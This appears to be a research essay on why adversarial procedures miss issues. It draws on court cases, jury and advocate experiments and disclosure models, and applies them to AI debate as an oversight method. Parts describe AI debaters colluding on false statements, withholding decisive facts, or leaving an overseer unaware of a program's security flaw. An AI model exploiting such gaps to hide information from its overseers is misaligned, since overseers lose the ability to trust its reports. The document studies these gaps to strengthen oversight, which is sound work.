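In October 2025 President Donald Trump called 300 members of the Illinois National Guard into federal service to protect immigration officers and federal property around Chicago. He relied on a statute that applies when a president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". Illinois and Chicago sued. Both sides took "regular forces" to mean civilian officers, such as immigration agents, and argued about whether those officers had been unable to do their work.

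April Perry, the trial judge, disagreed with both sides. She concluded from historical sources that the phrase meant the full-time army and navy, which the government had not tried to use. Illinois had not asked for this reading and did not defend it when the government attacked it on appeal. The appeals court avoided the question. When the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend Perry's order, it addressed her reading in a footnote and said Illinois had waived the point. Illinois did not respond to that either.

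It is unclear why the state ignored a ruling in its favour. Talking Points Memo's *One Amicus Brief May Have Given Supreme Court an Out* reports that critics worry the military reading might encourage a president to send in regular troops first. A state that wanted no soldiers on its streets might hesitate to make that argument. But there is no direct evidence of this, and the state's lawyers may have thought they had better arguments. The agreement between the two sides narrowed the question to whether civilian officers were "unable", and a judge deciding only that question could not conclude that the President had considered the wrong forces.

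In *Brief of Professor Martin S. Lederman as Amicus Curiae* (2025), Martin Lederman, a law professor and former Justice Department official, reopened the question by arguing that the President and his lawyers had misidentified the "regular forces". He argued that this was a simpler ground for decision than the dispute over "unable". Eight days later, in *Order in Pending Case* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court told both sides to file briefs on whether "regular forces" meant the regular military and, if so, how that affected the statute. Howe (2025), in *Trump administration and lawyers for Illinois and Chicago battle over president's deployment*, noted that the Court's question echoed Lederman's argument. The justices may have taken the question from his brief, but they could also have found it in Perry's opinion.

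Illinois then adopted the military reading, writing in the *Illinois Supplemental Letter Brief* (2025) that the answer to the Court's question "is yes". The government replied that the phrase most naturally meant the civilian forces who regularly carry out federal law, since the military usually does not do so and often cannot.

In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three not to suspend Perry's order. It held that "regular forces" probably meant the military. Because the Posse Comitatus Act generally forbids the military to execute the laws, the majority reasoned that a president needs some legal authority to use the military for that purpose before he can claim that he is unable to execute the laws with it. The majority found that the government had not identified any such authority. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed about the meaning of "regular forces" but would have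 decided nothing further, because the President had not yet made a finding about the military. He thought that the harder questions needed more briefing and possibly a hearing.

Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented and objected to how the issue had entered the case. By his count, Illinois had "either waived or forfeited" it three times, once in each court. He compared the majority's conduct to that of the appeals court in *Sineneng-Smith*. He wrote that if the justices doubted the parties' reading, they could have assumed it was correct without deciding the question, as they had done in other cases. On that assumption, he would have ruled for the government. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented separately and would also have kept to the arguments the parties had preserved.

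Law Dork's *Supreme Court, on a 6-3 vote, rejects Trump's effort* points out that Perry had ruled on the phrase and that the government was asking the Court to suspend her order. This weakens Alito's comparison with *Sineneng-Smith*, where the appeals judges introduced a question that had played no part in the trial court's decision. Here the justices examined a reason Perry had given for her order.

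A broader reply comes from Bernstein, in *Outsourcing Interpretation*. Alito had joined a 2024 decision holding that every statute has a "single, best meaning", which courts must find. Litigants argue for the meaning that suits them, and the best one may suit neither side. A court that chose only from what they offered would let the first litigants to arrive limit what the law could mean for everyone else. Bernstein contrasts this with a plaintiff who forgets to ask for a royalty, where only the plaintiff loses, and with an overlooked constitutional objection, which somebody else can raise later. This is Frost's concern about people outside the case, applied to the interpretation of statutes. (Bernstein is wrong on one detail, in saying that the decisions below had assumed the civilian reading. Perry had rejected it.)

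Alito's proposal to assume the reading without endorsing it answers part of this objection, because an assumption does not bind later courts. Bernstein responds that even a temporary order can last a long time, and that a court should not base one on a reading it suspects is wrong. They still disagree about whether one dispute should be governed for months by a doubtful reading so that the Court can decide the point later with better help.

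The military reading soon became part of the parties' arguments. In January 2026, the *Motion seeking summary affirmance and vacatur of partial stay pending appeal* (2026) quoted Perry's interpretation in asking the appeals court to uphold her order without a full hearing.

### A lawsuit without opponents

Unlike the parties in the previous four cases, those in *United States v. Johnson* (1943) did not want different outcomes. A landlord who wanted the courts to strike down wartime rent controls arranged for one of his tenants to sue him for charging too much. The tenant sued under a false name, never met the lawyer who appeared for him and did not read the complaint. He learned from a newspaper how much money the suit demanded. The trial court held the rent-control law unconstitutional.

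The federal government had joined the case to defend the law, so the trial judge heard arguments on both sides of the constitutional question. But the government also obtained a sworn statement from the tenant, who said he had sued at the landlord's request. It asked the trial judge to reopen the case because the two had staged the lawsuit, and the judge refused. The Supreme Court then threw out the judgment because there had never been a real dispute.

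Irving and colleagues raised a similar concern, that two debaters might collude on consistent but false statements. Collusion is unlikely to come out if only those who benefit from it know about it. In *Johnson*, the tenant's account reached the courts because a third participant with its own interest in the outcome presented it.

Courts guard against staged lawsuits by requiring an "honest and actual antagonistic assertion of rights", an old phrase that Souter quoted in the Oregon bank case. The insurance agents easily met that test because they wanted to stop the bank from selling insurance nationwide, even though neither side wanted to argue about the repeal. A test for genuine opposition can detect a staged lawsuit, but opponents who pass it because they disagree about the main question may still share a reason to avoid another one.

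### What counts of added issues can measure

People know about these cases because somebody noticed the missing point in time for a court to respond, and because the stakes were high enough for others to write about it, so the cases are not a representative sample. They also don't show how often a judge's own idea turns out to be right, since the Supreme Court picks its cases. The arguments that appeals judges introduced in the Oregon bank case and in *Dickerson* both failed in the Supreme Court, as did the overbreadth argument from *Sineneng-Smith* when it returned in *Hansen*. The reading in *Trump v. Illinois* succeeded, at least provisionally.

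Two groups of political scientists have tried to count such cases more systematically. McGuire and Palmer (1995) reported that the justices decided issues the parties had not raised in a "significant minority" of their cases. Epstein and colleagues checked the briefs and, in virtually every case McGuire and Palmer had identified, found the issue in at least one litigant's brief. They concluded that the earlier result came from how McGuire and Palmer had collected their data. They also concluded that amicus briefs are generally not a source of important issues for the Court.

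The correction suggests that the justices rarely invent the issues they decide, and that *Trump v. Illinois*, where an amicus pressed a point the parties had dropped, is unusual. But an issue's appearance in a brief is only a rough sign that someone argued it. The insurance agents' opening brief in the appeals court mentioned the repeal of the 1916 law, but their lawyer then declined to argue the point.

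Even a perfect count of this kind would miss most of the omissions described here. In the Oregon bank case and *Dickerson*, the appeals judges raised the question that the parties had avoided, so it was the main subject of the appeal by the time each case reached the Supreme Court. Comparing the Supreme Court's opinions with the litigants' briefs would show no new issue in either case. The count would also miss *Kennedy*, because the justices could not raise an issue about a statute they had never heard of.

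Judges can add only the issues they notice. Suppose they add five issues in every 100 cases. If they notice half of the issues the parties leave out, and raise every one they notice, the parties left out ten. If they notice one in fifty, the parties left out 250. The court records would show five added issues either way, so we can't tell from them which assumption is closer to the truth.

Judges may also notice an issue and say nothing, because under party presentation they are supposed to leave it to the parties. Judge Silberman would have decided the Oregon bank case without asking whether the law existed. If more judges shared his view, judges would add fewer issues even though lawyers missed just as many. Some added issues also do not count as unraised issues in the relevant sense, because they would not have changed a correct decision.

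A second reviewer could, in principle, help estimate how many issues were omitted. Suppose two reviewers read the same case files independently, and one found 20 omitted issues and the other 15, with 10 on both lists. A standard method for estimating animal populations would put the total at 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. The method assumes that issues found by one reviewer are no more or less likely than the rest to be found by the other. Lawyers with the same training tend to notice and overlook the same things, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. In *Kennedy*, all nine justices and the lawyers on both sides missed the same statute, so comparing their lists would have suggested that nothing was missing.

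### Courts where one side has no lawyer

The Supreme Court is also an odd place to look for missed arguments, because it attracts some of the best lawyers in the country. Missed arguments are likely to be much more common in courts that handle debt cases, where creditors nearly always have lawyers. *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2020) found that fewer than 10 percent of defendants in these cases had a lawyer. In the places with available data, more than 70 percent of the cases ended in a default judgment, usually because the defendant never responded.

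A default judgment is close to a consultancy in which the judge asks no questions. The debt may be too old to enforce, the defendant may have already paid it, or the company suing may be unable to prove that it owns the debt. A court will not generally check whether the debt is too old unless the defendant raises that defence. These omissions form a blind spot because they repeatedly involve the same kinds of defence and disadvantage defendants.

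But the default rate does not measure how many decisions were wrong, because many of the people who do not respond owe the money and have no defence. To find out how many had a good defence, a researcher would have to check each claim against facts that the file may not contain, such as the date of the last payment or whether the collector sued the right person. The creditor has no reason to volunteer a fact that would defeat the claim, and a defendant who never responded has added nothing to the file.

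## Laboratory experiments with human advocates

In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter writes the case and can compare all the facts with what the judge heard, which incomplete court files don't allow. Asking participants how much of the truth came out would be a poor substitute. *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) found that litigants' sense of how much truth an adversarial procedure had produced depended heavily on the outcome, while their view of an inquisitorial procedure did not.

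### Opposing speakers and a biased judge

In the early 1970s John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, began a series of experiments on trial procedure at the University of North Carolina with their student Allan Lind. They started with the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's claim that a judge tends to settle too early on a familiar explanation, and that hearing two opposed accounts keeps the question open.

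Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972), in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making*, gave some participants a bias against one party in a case. Either two people then presented the facts, one for each side, or one person presented them all, and the participants judged the case. According to *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of such experiments, the biased participants were less biased after the adversarial presentation.

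This experiment gives some support to Miller's argument that party presentation guards against a judge's own leanings. But it is not evidence about omissions, because the experimenters supplied the facts and the presenters did not have to find any. The usual objection is that a real inquisitorial judge studies the file and asks questions, whereas participants in the inquisitorial version listened to one speaker. The two versions differed in the number of speakers as well as in whether anyone disagreed, so part of the benefit may have come from hearing the facts sorted by side.

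### How hard advocates search

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied the lawyers instead of the judge. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in a case about a tavern fight. Zemp knocked his friend Adams to the floor and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether Adams had acted in self-defence.

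Each student had five chances to buy facts about the fight, using points they believed would affect their pay. Each additional fact cost more than the last, much as new evidence gets harder to find as a real investigation goes on. The students then chose which of their facts to pass on to the judge. Half of them represented one of the two men and expected to earn more if that man won. The experimenters told the others to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and the verdict did not affect their pay. The experimenters also controlled whether 25, 50 or 75 percent of the facts a student found were favourable to the student's side.

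Partisan students searched harder than neutral students only when most of the facts were unfavourable. When a quarter of the facts were favourable, the partisans bought about 26 facts on average and the neutral students about 20. When at least half were favourable, the two groups bought about the same number.

The partisans then withheld almost everything that hurt their side, while the neutral students passed on favourable and unfavourable facts in nearly the proportions they had found. When the facts were evenly balanced, two opposing partisans gave the judge a balanced picture. When the facts favoured one party by 75 to 25, two partisans presented a split of about 64 to 36, which made the weaker case look stronger than it was. Two neutral students kept the split at 75 to 25. When a partisan faced a neutral student, the evidence shifted by roughly ten percentage points towards the partisan's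 side, whichever party the facts favoured.

Rough arithmetic explains the 64 to 36 split. Partisans with the weaker case bought an average of 27.5 facts when they faced another partisan, and about seven of those would have been favourable. Partisans with the stronger case bought only 17, of which about 13 would have been favourable. If each side presents only the facts that help it, the weaker side supplies seven out of 20, or 35 percent. The shift therefore seems to come partly from the weaker side's extra effort and partly from the stronger side stopping early, since an advocate who expects to win has little reason to keep looking. However, the stronger side's searches were not reliably shorter than those of neutral students.

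Lind and colleagues see an advantage in this because the first facts found may be unrepresentative by chance, and a procedure that makes the losing side investigate further compensates for that. They concede that if the first facts are representative, the judge will underestimate the stronger case. The experiment can't show how often the shift would bring a judge closer to the truth, because the researchers set the proportions in advance and nobody gave a verdict.

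Rivalry also did not increase the total amount of evidence presented. Pairs of students presented about 18 to 20 different facts under every procedure, with no reliable difference between procedures. The study's design weakens this evidence, because the students worked in separate cubicles, some without a real opponent, and the researchers matched them into pairs afterwards. Each group also had only five to ten pairs, so a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

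To the researchers' surprise, partisans passed on slightly more damaging facts when their opponent was also a partisan. Lind and colleagues suspected that these students had misread some damaging facts as helpful, since those who overestimated how much of the evidence favoured them also tended to present a lower share of favourable facts (correlation −0.60). Later work makes this plausible. Engel cites an experiment in which people were randomly assigned to represent a plaintiff or a defendant as evidence that people can become partisan while believing they are impartial. The review article *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that playing an adversarial role distorts how people interpret evidence. In the tavern case, this distortion may have led partisans to give the judge damaging facts by accident, but it could just as easily lead an advocate to discard an important fact because it seems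 irrelevant.

### When only one side knows

The law students could all buy facts from the same source. But in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) studied disputes in which one party knew something damaging about its own case. They called the party that should lose Mr. Wrong and the opponent Mr. Right. A referee divided the money at stake between them.

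In the adversarial version, the parties controlled the investigation and the presentation of the facts, and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the investigation, and the parties took part only as witnesses with an interest in the result. In both versions, Mr. Wrong could try to keep the damaging fact hidden.

The inquisitorial procedure was better at revealing the damaging fact and produced more accurate decisions when only Mr. Wrong had any information about that fact. The adversarial procedure did better on both measures when Mr. Right had a clue to what Mr. Wrong was hiding.

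A plausible explanation is that a clue is most useful to someone who wants to follow it up and is free to do so. In the dispute about the leaking roof, suppose that only the builder knows the tiles were recalled. The homeowner wants to expose the defect but does not know what to ask, and a judge who questions the builder about each material in turn might do better. But a homeowner who has found a torn recall notice in the skip will press the point, while a judge who has not seen the notice may never ask about the tiles. An opponent's motive to expose a fact therefore helps much less when the opponent has no sign that the fact exists.

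The experiment's main weakness as evidence about real courts is that it compared two extremes. Lawyers take an active part in many inquisitorial trials. American litigants can demand documents from each other and question witnesses under oath before trial, which can produce the sort of clue that Mr. Right lacked. The experimenters also assigned the disputes, whereas a real party with a damaging secret has good reason to settle before anyone discovers it. The cases that reach a courtroom may therefore contain fewer such secrets, or better hidden ones.

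### How people read an advocate's silence

A judge might infer that something is missing even if the damaging fact never comes out. If the party likely to know more produces nothing in its own favour, it may have nothing favourable to produce. The economist Hyun Song Shin had argued that this inference could make adversarial decisions more accurate than inquisitorial ones.

Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that people did not reason this way in disputes where the decisive fact stayed hidden. Decision makers were more inclined to divide the money equally in the adversarial version than in the inquisitorial version. According to Block and Parker's 2004 account of the study, the inquisitorial decisions in these disputes were also more accurate. An equal split is an understandable response to two unsupported stories, but it gives Mr. Wrong half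 the money for keeping quiet. The finding may not apply to a judge who must choose a single winner, as in most trials and AI debates.

Experiments on markets test the inference from silence more directly. In theory, a seller with good news about a product will disclose it, so buyers should take silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, found that receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, and that those with private information took advantage of this by not always disclosing it. Once the experimenters began telling participants after each round what the others had withheld, behaviour slowly moved towards full disclosure.

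Jurors rarely get that kind of feedback. Most sit on few cases and never find out what the lawyers left out. They may still be warier of lawyers than the participants were of each other, so the results are only indirect evidence about juries. Someone training an AI judge could provide the feedback, but only on practice cases where they already know what is missing.

People disclose more when the decision is easier. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann varied the cost of revealing private information and whether participants decided simultaneously or, in effect, one after another. Almost everyone revealed their information when the cost was low and decisions were sequential, conditions that reduce how many steps ahead a person has to think. This is mildly encouraging for AI debate, because debaters also take turns and a short statement takes little compute.

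*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* suggests that when a seller discloses one attribute of a product and withholds another, the contrast should help a buyer guess that the second is unfavourable. But the buyer must know that the second attribute exists. A homeowner will wonder about a blank beside "recalls" on a form that gives the price and weight of the tiles, but will see nothing wrong if the form has no line for recalls. The same limit applies to the other market experiments, in which receivers knew that there was something to disclose. Those experiments test how people interpret silence on a question they know about, but a judge who has never thought of the question won't notice the silence.

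People can also be too suspicious. In an experiment that Engel describes, an expert testified that the findings weakly supported a claim, and the people deciding the case treated this as evidence against the claim. They may have assumed that the expert would have offered stronger evidence if it existed. That assumption is sensible for a partisan who has searched hard for support, but not for an expert who is frankly reporting one modest result.

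### When a rival exposes the flaw

Even if an advocate finds and raises the missing point, the judge may get the answer wrong. Research on expert witnesses helps distinguish this failure from an omission.

Competition between experts has produced fairly good results when the task is simple. In *Adversarial Competition, Expert Testimony, and Decision Making*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) found that competing led two experts to make more truthful statements and helped the people they advised make better decisions. This contradicted theories predicting that people will ignore statements that cost nothing to make. But their later study of easy and difficult problems, *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009), found that testimony from competing experts was not enough by itself to make unsophisticated participants perform like sophisticated ones.

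Studies of mock jurors are less encouraging. Kovera reports in *Expert Evidence* that experts do identify the flaws in research they are asked to testify against. Hearing this testimony seems to make jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general, but no better at distinguishing sound methods from unsound ones. Jurors appear to conclude that the experts say what they are paid to say, or that scientists in the field disagree. Cross-examination does not seem to make jurors more sensitive to flaws in method either.

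Wrong verdicts are therefore a poor measure of unraised issues, because some of them occur when an advocate raised a point that the judge could not use. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to record both what the judge heard and what the judge decided. Lind and colleagues did the first of these by tracking each fact from purchase to presentation.

### Students and small cases

Engel defends artificial experiments by arguing that simplification lets researchers rule out competing explanations. But simplification also makes it less certain that the result applies outside the laboratory. The law students in the tavern case had no reputation to protect and no client to face afterwards, and points represented weeks of work. An experienced lawyer would also know which kinds of fact tend to matter. The number of facts the students found is therefore a poor guide to how much real lawyers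 miss. The difference between partisan and neutral students is more likely to hold elsewhere, because both groups worked under the same artificial conditions. The motive behind the difference is also not unique to students, since anyone who is losing has more to gain from another fact.

The more serious gap is that the experiments tested silence only about facts that helped one side. Every fact for sale in the tavern case helped either Adams or Zemp, and Mr. Wrong's secret would always have helped Mr. Right. Neither design included a fact that both parties preferred to hide, like one the builder and the homeowner might agree not to mention, or the possible repeal that both sides declined to argue in the Oregon bank case. Nor did either include a fact that no one in the courtroom knew or thought to look up, like the military law in *Kennedy*. An experimenter could create the first situation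 by making disclosure hurt both advocates, and the second by leaving the decisive fact out of the supplied materials.

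## Models of when competing advocates reveal everything

Economists have worked out mathematically when an advocate who can withhold facts but cannot lie will tell a judge everything. The results depend on assumptions about who knows which facts, who gains from each of them, and how the judge interprets silence. How far the results apply to courts or AI debate depends on how well those assumptions fit.

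### Why silence can force disclosure

Suppose a court will pay a builder whatever it thinks a finished roof is worth. It knows that the value is $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 or $5,000, each equally likely, and the builder has an accurate survey showing which. The builder can show the survey or hold it back but cannot alter it. If every builder stayed silent, the court would pay the average, $3,000, so a builder with a $5,000 roof would do better to show the survey. Once the court expects this, silence means that the roof is worth at most $4,000, and the average falls to $2,500. The builder with a $4,000 roof now gains by showing the survey too, which lowers the average for the rest to $2,000. The same reasoning then applies to the $3,000 roof and the $2,000 roof. Only the builder with the worst roof gains nothing by showing the survey, and the court correctly takes silence to mean $1,000.

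Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who has verifiable data about a product and earns more the more the buyer orders. It proves that the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase in every equilibrium, meaning any situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour and everyone's beliefs fit how the others behave. Economists call this result unravelling. Milgrom credited essentially the same argument to the economist Sanford Grossman, and suggested that such models could also describe "courtroom battles".

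The result does not depend on having an opponent, so if its assumptions held for AI systems, a consultancy would reveal as much as a debate. But the assumptions are demanding. The advocate must be able to prove every relevant fact at no cost, and the judge must know which way the advocate wants to push the decision. The judge must also know that the advocate has the proof. Milgrom acknowledged that this last assumption is extreme, since it amounts to letting the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

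Limits on the judge's attention also weaken the result. Suppose the salesman has ten facts and the buyer can take in only three. Milgrom showed that the salesman may then always report the three most favourable, while the buyer assumes that the other seven are no better than the weakest of those three. The buyer is suspicious enough but never learns the other seven. A judge in a short debate could be in the same position.

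Unravelling can also fail when the judge has only two choices. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, give the example of an employer who can hire or reject an applicant but cannot adjust the wage. If the average applicant is worth more than the wage, there is an equilibrium in which no applicant proves anything and the employer hires them all. The best applicant could prove their ability but would only get the same job at the same pay. According to *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022), voluntary disclosure can in this way leave a large share of bad cases mixed in with the good ones, even if the sender can prove any true fact. Most verdicts are also choices between two options, so a party the judge already favours may have no reason to say more.

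### What an opponent adds

When a judge must choose between two verdicts, having opposing advocates can prevent a wrong choice. If the advocates want opposite verdicts, one of them wants the right one. If that advocate knows all the facts and can prove them, showing them to the judge will reverse a wrong decision. A wrong verdict therefore cannot survive as long as both advocates act in their own best interest. The judge does not have to be suspicious of anyone or know in advance what evidence exists, but does have to understand the evidence the advocates present.

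Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional belief that competition brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary when the judge reasons well about the parties' motives and already knows which issues are relevant, because unravelling can then bring out the information. If the judge lacks that sophistication or knowledge, competition is not generally enough, but it can make up for what the judge lacks if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

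For litigation, the encyclopedia article *Paul Milgrom* gives the conditions more concretely. Both parties must be equally well informed and have verifiable evidence that demonstrates the truth. One of them must prefer the decision that even a naive judge would reach with full information. In the dispute over the leaking roof, this last condition fails if neither side wants a verdict that blames the tiles.

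Real advocates can also make false claims, at some risk to themselves. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) models sources who can misreport a fact but face a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. When two opposed sources compete, both tell the truth if the right decision is clear, but each sometimes lies in close cases. Adding a second source helps the decision-maker if that source faces a large enough penalty for lying. Otherwise, its distortions can outweigh its value as a check on the first. A sufficiently sceptical decision-maker can even do better with one source than with two. Opposed interests therefore protect a judge less reliably when the judge cannot check what the advocates say.

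### When the advocate may have nothing to disclose

Silence is harder to interpret when the advocate may not have the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. If unravelling held, they would release it. In Dye's model they need not, because investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding a bad forecast or has no forecast.

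Suppose roofs are now worth anything from $0 to $6,000, with all values equally likely, and only three builders in four have a survey. A builder with no survey cannot prove that none exists. The court's payment after silence must equal the average value of two groups of roofs: those without a survey, and those whose survey shows less than that payment. Only $2,000 satisfies this condition. A quarter of all builders have no survey, and their roofs are worth $3,000 on average. Another quarter (a third of the three-quarters with surveys) have surveys showing less than $2,000, and their roofs average $1,000. Because the two groups are the same size, their combined average is $2,000.

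Builders whose surveys show less than $2,000 therefore do better by hiding them. The cost falls partly on builders with nothing to hide, because someone with a $5,000 roof and no survey also receives $2,000. If 99 percent of builders had surveys, the payment for silence would fall to about $545, and fewer builders would hide their surveys. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) shows more generally that a receiver who expects the sender to have more evidence is more suspicious of an incomplete disclosure. Jin and colleagues found that, in practice, people tend not to be suspicious enough of silence.

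Adding a rival need not make an advocate in Dye's position disclose more, as Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) show in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*. In their model, each advocate may be uninformed, and informed advocates have separate pieces of evidence. If disclosing and concealing are both free, each advocate discloses exactly what they would have disclosed alone. This is because each wants their own contribution to leave the judge with as favourable a belief as possible, whatever the others say. The judge gains the rival's evidence but gets no more evidence from the first advocate.

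If disclosure is expensive, however, a rival makes each advocate disclose less. When an advocate's evidence is only just worth the expense of presenting, staying silent makes the judge think worse of their case than the evidence warrants, but the advocate expects the rival's evidence to correct part of that error. The judge can end up worse informed than with one advocate, even if the two have opposite interests. If concealment is expensive instead, for example because of a fine for evidence that later comes to light, a rival makes each advocate disclose more. Silence then makes the judge think better of an advocate's case than the hidden evidence warrants, but the advocate expects the rival to correct that too, and so gains less from hiding it. Kartik and colleagues conclude that disclosure costs weaken the case for adversarial procedures in litigation. An AI debater needs little compute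 to make a statement, but a strict word limit may work like a disclosure cost, because each point leaves less room for others.

### Paying advocates to search

In all these models, the advocates either already have the evidence or do not. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, considered how to pay people to look for evidence when pay can depend only on the resulting decision. They argued for giving opposed causes to separate advocates instead of asking one investigator to look into both.

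Suppose a town must decide whether to widen a road, close it to cars or leave it alone. Evidence for only one of the changes would justify making it, but evidence for both would cancel out, and the town would leave the road as it is. A search for evidence on either side succeeds 40 percent of the time. If the town paid an investigator for recommending no change, someone who had not searched could collect the money, so it offers a bonus only if the road changes.

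An investigator who looks into only one cause has a 40 percent chance of the bonus. Looking into both raises this to 48 percent, the chance that exactly one of the searches succeeds (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). The second search takes as much work as the first but adds only eight percentage points. An investigator who has already found evidence for widening the road has even less reason to continue, because evidence for closing it would put the bonus at risk. An investigator who found both kinds of evidence would be tempted to hide one.

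Now suppose the town hires two advocates and pays each a bonus only if it adopts that advocate's cause. If one advocate is searching, the other raises their own chance of a bonus from zero to 24 percent (0.4 × 0.6) by searching too. This is three times the incentive that the single investigator had for the second search, so a smaller bonus is enough.

*Partisan Advocates* extends this line of work to contracts that can also reward the information an agent provides, and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents. The experiment by Lind and colleagues is a partial counterexample, because its neutral law students often searched as hard as the partisans. People may investigate out of a sense of duty, which these models omit.

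A more serious limitation for unraised issues is that someone must choose the causes in advance. The town pays for evidence for and against widening the road. If a bridge under the road is about to fail, neither advocate has a reason to inspect it unless the damage would support their cause.

### The zero-sum argument

The case for full disclosure is simpler in a strictly zero-sum debate. Suppose the judge gives a score between 0 and 1, which one debater wants to raise and the other wants to lower. Any fact that would change the score helps one of them. If that debater knows the fact, can convey it to the judge and still has a turn left, withholding it would be a mistake. This argument does not require a suspicious judge, and the debaters cannot share the kind of motive for silence that the builder and the homeowner had.

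But the argument covers only facts that would change the score and that are known to a debater who gains from them. It therefore does not apply to a fact that neither debater has found, like the military law in *Kennedy*. Greater rewards for winning might lead debaters to search longer, but would not give them any information about where to look.

Debaters may also leave out a flaw that both answers share. Say the judge must blame either careless work or a storm, and gives them probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. News of the recall would raise the probability of bad tiles to 80 percent and reduce the other two to 12 and 8. Careless work would still be one and a half times as likely as the storm, so a judge limited to those two answers would give the same verdict. Neither debater gains by mentioning the recall, although it is the most important fact in the case. Letting debaters choose their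 own answers helps when one of them knows about the flaw before choosing, since that debater could then win by blaming the tiles.

A separate problem is that even a correct verdict may not reflect effects outside the question. The same tiles might be on the roof of a nearby school, but that doesn't affect who should pay the homeowner's bill. Two AI systems debating whether a program calculates wages correctly gain nothing by mentioning that it also saves employees' passwords in a public file. The debate can reach the right answer about the wages and still leave its overseer unaware of the more urgent problem.

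### How much a critic's silence is worth

The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows how much a judge can learn from silence. An AI system's answer contains a decisive flaw with probability 0.3. A critic that gains by raising the flaw notices it with probability 0.8, and never reports a flaw that isn't there. The critic says nothing. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the answer is nevertheless flawed:

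P(flaw given silence) = P(flaw and silence) ÷ [P(flaw and silence) + P(no flaw and silence)]

With one critic, a flaw and silence occur together with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, because the critic misses one flaw in five. A sound answer always produces silence and has probability 0.7. The result is 0.06 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.079. The same calculation covers the other cases:

| Who could raise the flaw | Flaw and silence | No flaw and silence | Chance of a flaw after silence |
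|---|---|---|---|
| One critic that gains by raising it | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.7 | 0.079 |
| Two such critics that miss flaws independently | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.012 | 0.7 | 0.017 |
| Two identical critics that miss the same flaws | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.7 | 0.079 |
| Critics that gain nothing by raising it | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The critic would profit from reporting bad news, so the critic's silence reassures the judge here. In Dye's model silence was a bad sign, because the builder stays silent to hide bad news. A judge therefore has to know what a speaker wants before drawing conclusions from what they leave out.

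The second critic helps only if it catches flaws that the first one misses. A judge who treats two identical critics as independent will put the risk of a flaw after both are silent at 0.017 when it is 0.079, more than four times as high. Most real pairs probably fall between these extremes. If the second critic catches 40 percent of the flaws that the first one misses, the risk is 0.036 ÷ 0.736, or about 0.049.

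Doubt about the critic's motive matters even more in this example. Suppose there is an even chance that the critic gains nothing by raising this flaw. The critic then stays silent about a flawed answer with probability 0.6 (half of 0.2 plus half of 1), and the risk that an answer is flawed after the critic stays silent is 0.18 ÷ 0.88, or about 0.20. A critic that notices 99 percent of flaws, with the same doubt about its motive, would reduce the risk only to about 0.18. Ensuring that the original critic gains by raising the flaw would reduce it to 0.079.

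These figures depend on numbers that an overseer would rarely know. An experimenter can plant flaws to estimate how often a critic notices them, but the estimate may not apply to kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

### Feature debates

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, put several of these ideas into a formal model of AI debate. In their "feature debates", the world is an endless list of features, each with a value from 0 to 1, and the right answer to a question is a number that depends on some of them. Both debaters can see every feature. Each proposes an answer between 0 and 1, and they then take turns revealing features until each has revealed *N*. The judge starts with accurate probabilities for the possible worlds and updates them correctly as features come out. The first debater's reward is

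|judge's final belief − second answer| − |judge's final belief − first answer|

and the second debater's reward is the negative of this, so the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

The debaters in this model do not lie, because the judge can check a feature and punish a false claim that the opponent points out. But the judge takes the revealed features at face value, ignoring that the debaters chose them. The judge therefore draws no conclusions from what the debaters leave out, unlike the buyer in Milgrom's model.

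The main positive result is that honest answers win whenever the question depends on no more than *N* features. Either debater can then reveal all the relevant features alone, which shows the judge the right answer regardless of what the opponent reveals. A debater who gives a wrong answer therefore risks losing to one who gives the right answer.

This guarantee can fail when the answer depends on even one more feature than each debater can reveal. Suppose each debater may reveal ten features, and a roof counts as sound only if all eleven of its parts are perfect. Perfect parts are extremely rare, but all eleven parts of this roof are perfect. After the honest debater reveals ten of them, the judge still thinks the eleventh is almost certainly imperfect and concludes that the roof is unsound. The opponent only has to avoid revealing the last part, and can do so by revealing irrelevant features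 such as the colour of the gutters. In the worst case, the judge's error is as large as the scale allows. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

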